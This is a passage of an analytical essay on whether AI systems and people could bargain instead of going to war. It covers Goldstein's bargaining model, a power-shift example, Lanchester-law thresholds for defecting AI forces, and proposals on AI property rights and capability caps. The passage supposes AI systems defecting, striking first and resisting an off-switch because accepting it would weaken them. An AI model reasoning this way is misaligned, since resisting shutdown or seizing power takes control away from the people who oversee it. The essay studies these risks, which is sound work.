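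Goldstein gives several reasons why such deals might fail, including that the sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI systems put their chance at 75%, they will demand at least 60% of the prize. If people put their own chance at 60%, they will demand at least 48%. The demands add up to 108%, so no division satisfies both.

He thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. A test score does not translate into a chance of winning a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and each side has a reason to bluff. People may also refuse to believe that AI systems could ever be a serious opponent, in which case they would offer nothing.

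A fast shift in power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the prize is 100 points a year for two years, a war would destroy 40 of those 200 points, and the AI systems' chance of winning will rise from 10% this year to 90% next year. If people fight now, they can expect 90% of the remaining 160 points, or 144. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 128, made up of 100 this year and 28 next year, when the AI systems could demand at least 72. People would therefore do better to attack at once, even if the AI systems offered them everything this year.

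A promise by the AI systems not to use their future strength would solve the problem, but nothing would force them to keep it. They might also foresee the attack and strike first. Goldstein notes that the most obvious compromises have the same problem. An AI that accepted an off-switch would immediately become weaker, and people who let it improve itself would soon face a stronger opponent.

The model applies only to a middle range of capability. Goldstein excludes systems so powerful that they would lose almost nothing by fighting people, because they would have no reason to bargain. Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict could be terrible for people but not bad by the AI systems' own standards. The model also treats each side as a single party, although some AI systems would probably side with people and some people with AI.

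People and AI systems can reach a deal more easily when peace is worth more to them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, as corporations can. Systems that earned money by trading with people would lose that income in a war, so they would need a better chance of winning before they attempted one. But they could spend the money on chips, robots and allies, which would improve their chance of winning. The proposal would make defection less likely only if the first effect were larger than the second.

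### Capability gains without new delegation

Companies can replace a model much faster than a country can rebuild its power grid or army, so the decisive threshold can fall even if AI systems are not deployed more widely. Suppose a law limits AI systems to 15% of a country's forces. If each AI unit is nine times as effective as the units it would fight, defectors need 25% of the forces under Lanchester's square law, which is well above the limit. If a new model quadruples that advantage to 36 times, they need only about 14%. A country already at its 15% limit would then be past the threshold, though it had obeyed the law and added no AI units.

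That would take two years at one doubling a year, or one year at twice that pace. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so such a change of pace is realistic for test scores. Nobody knows how far test scores translate into an advantage in a conflict, and there is little time to find out if recent forecasts are right that AI will outdo the best human researchers as early as 2027.

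The threshold need not fall as AI becomes more capable if loyal systems improve equally fast. In Lanchester's laws, the outcome depends on the defectors' advantage over everything on the other side, including AI that still obeys people. An upgrade that makes every robot in an army twice as good doesn't change the balance between defecting and loyal robots. It does make the robots stronger relative to human soldiers, and if all the robots defect together, the upgrade doesn't help the human side.

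Rapid progress also makes agreements harder, because each new model changes the odds that the last agreement depended on. Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, ruling out self-improvement, and measuring militarily relevant abilities better. A government that limited only how much AI systems run would have to reconsider the limit whenever a developer released a stronger model or began using one internally.
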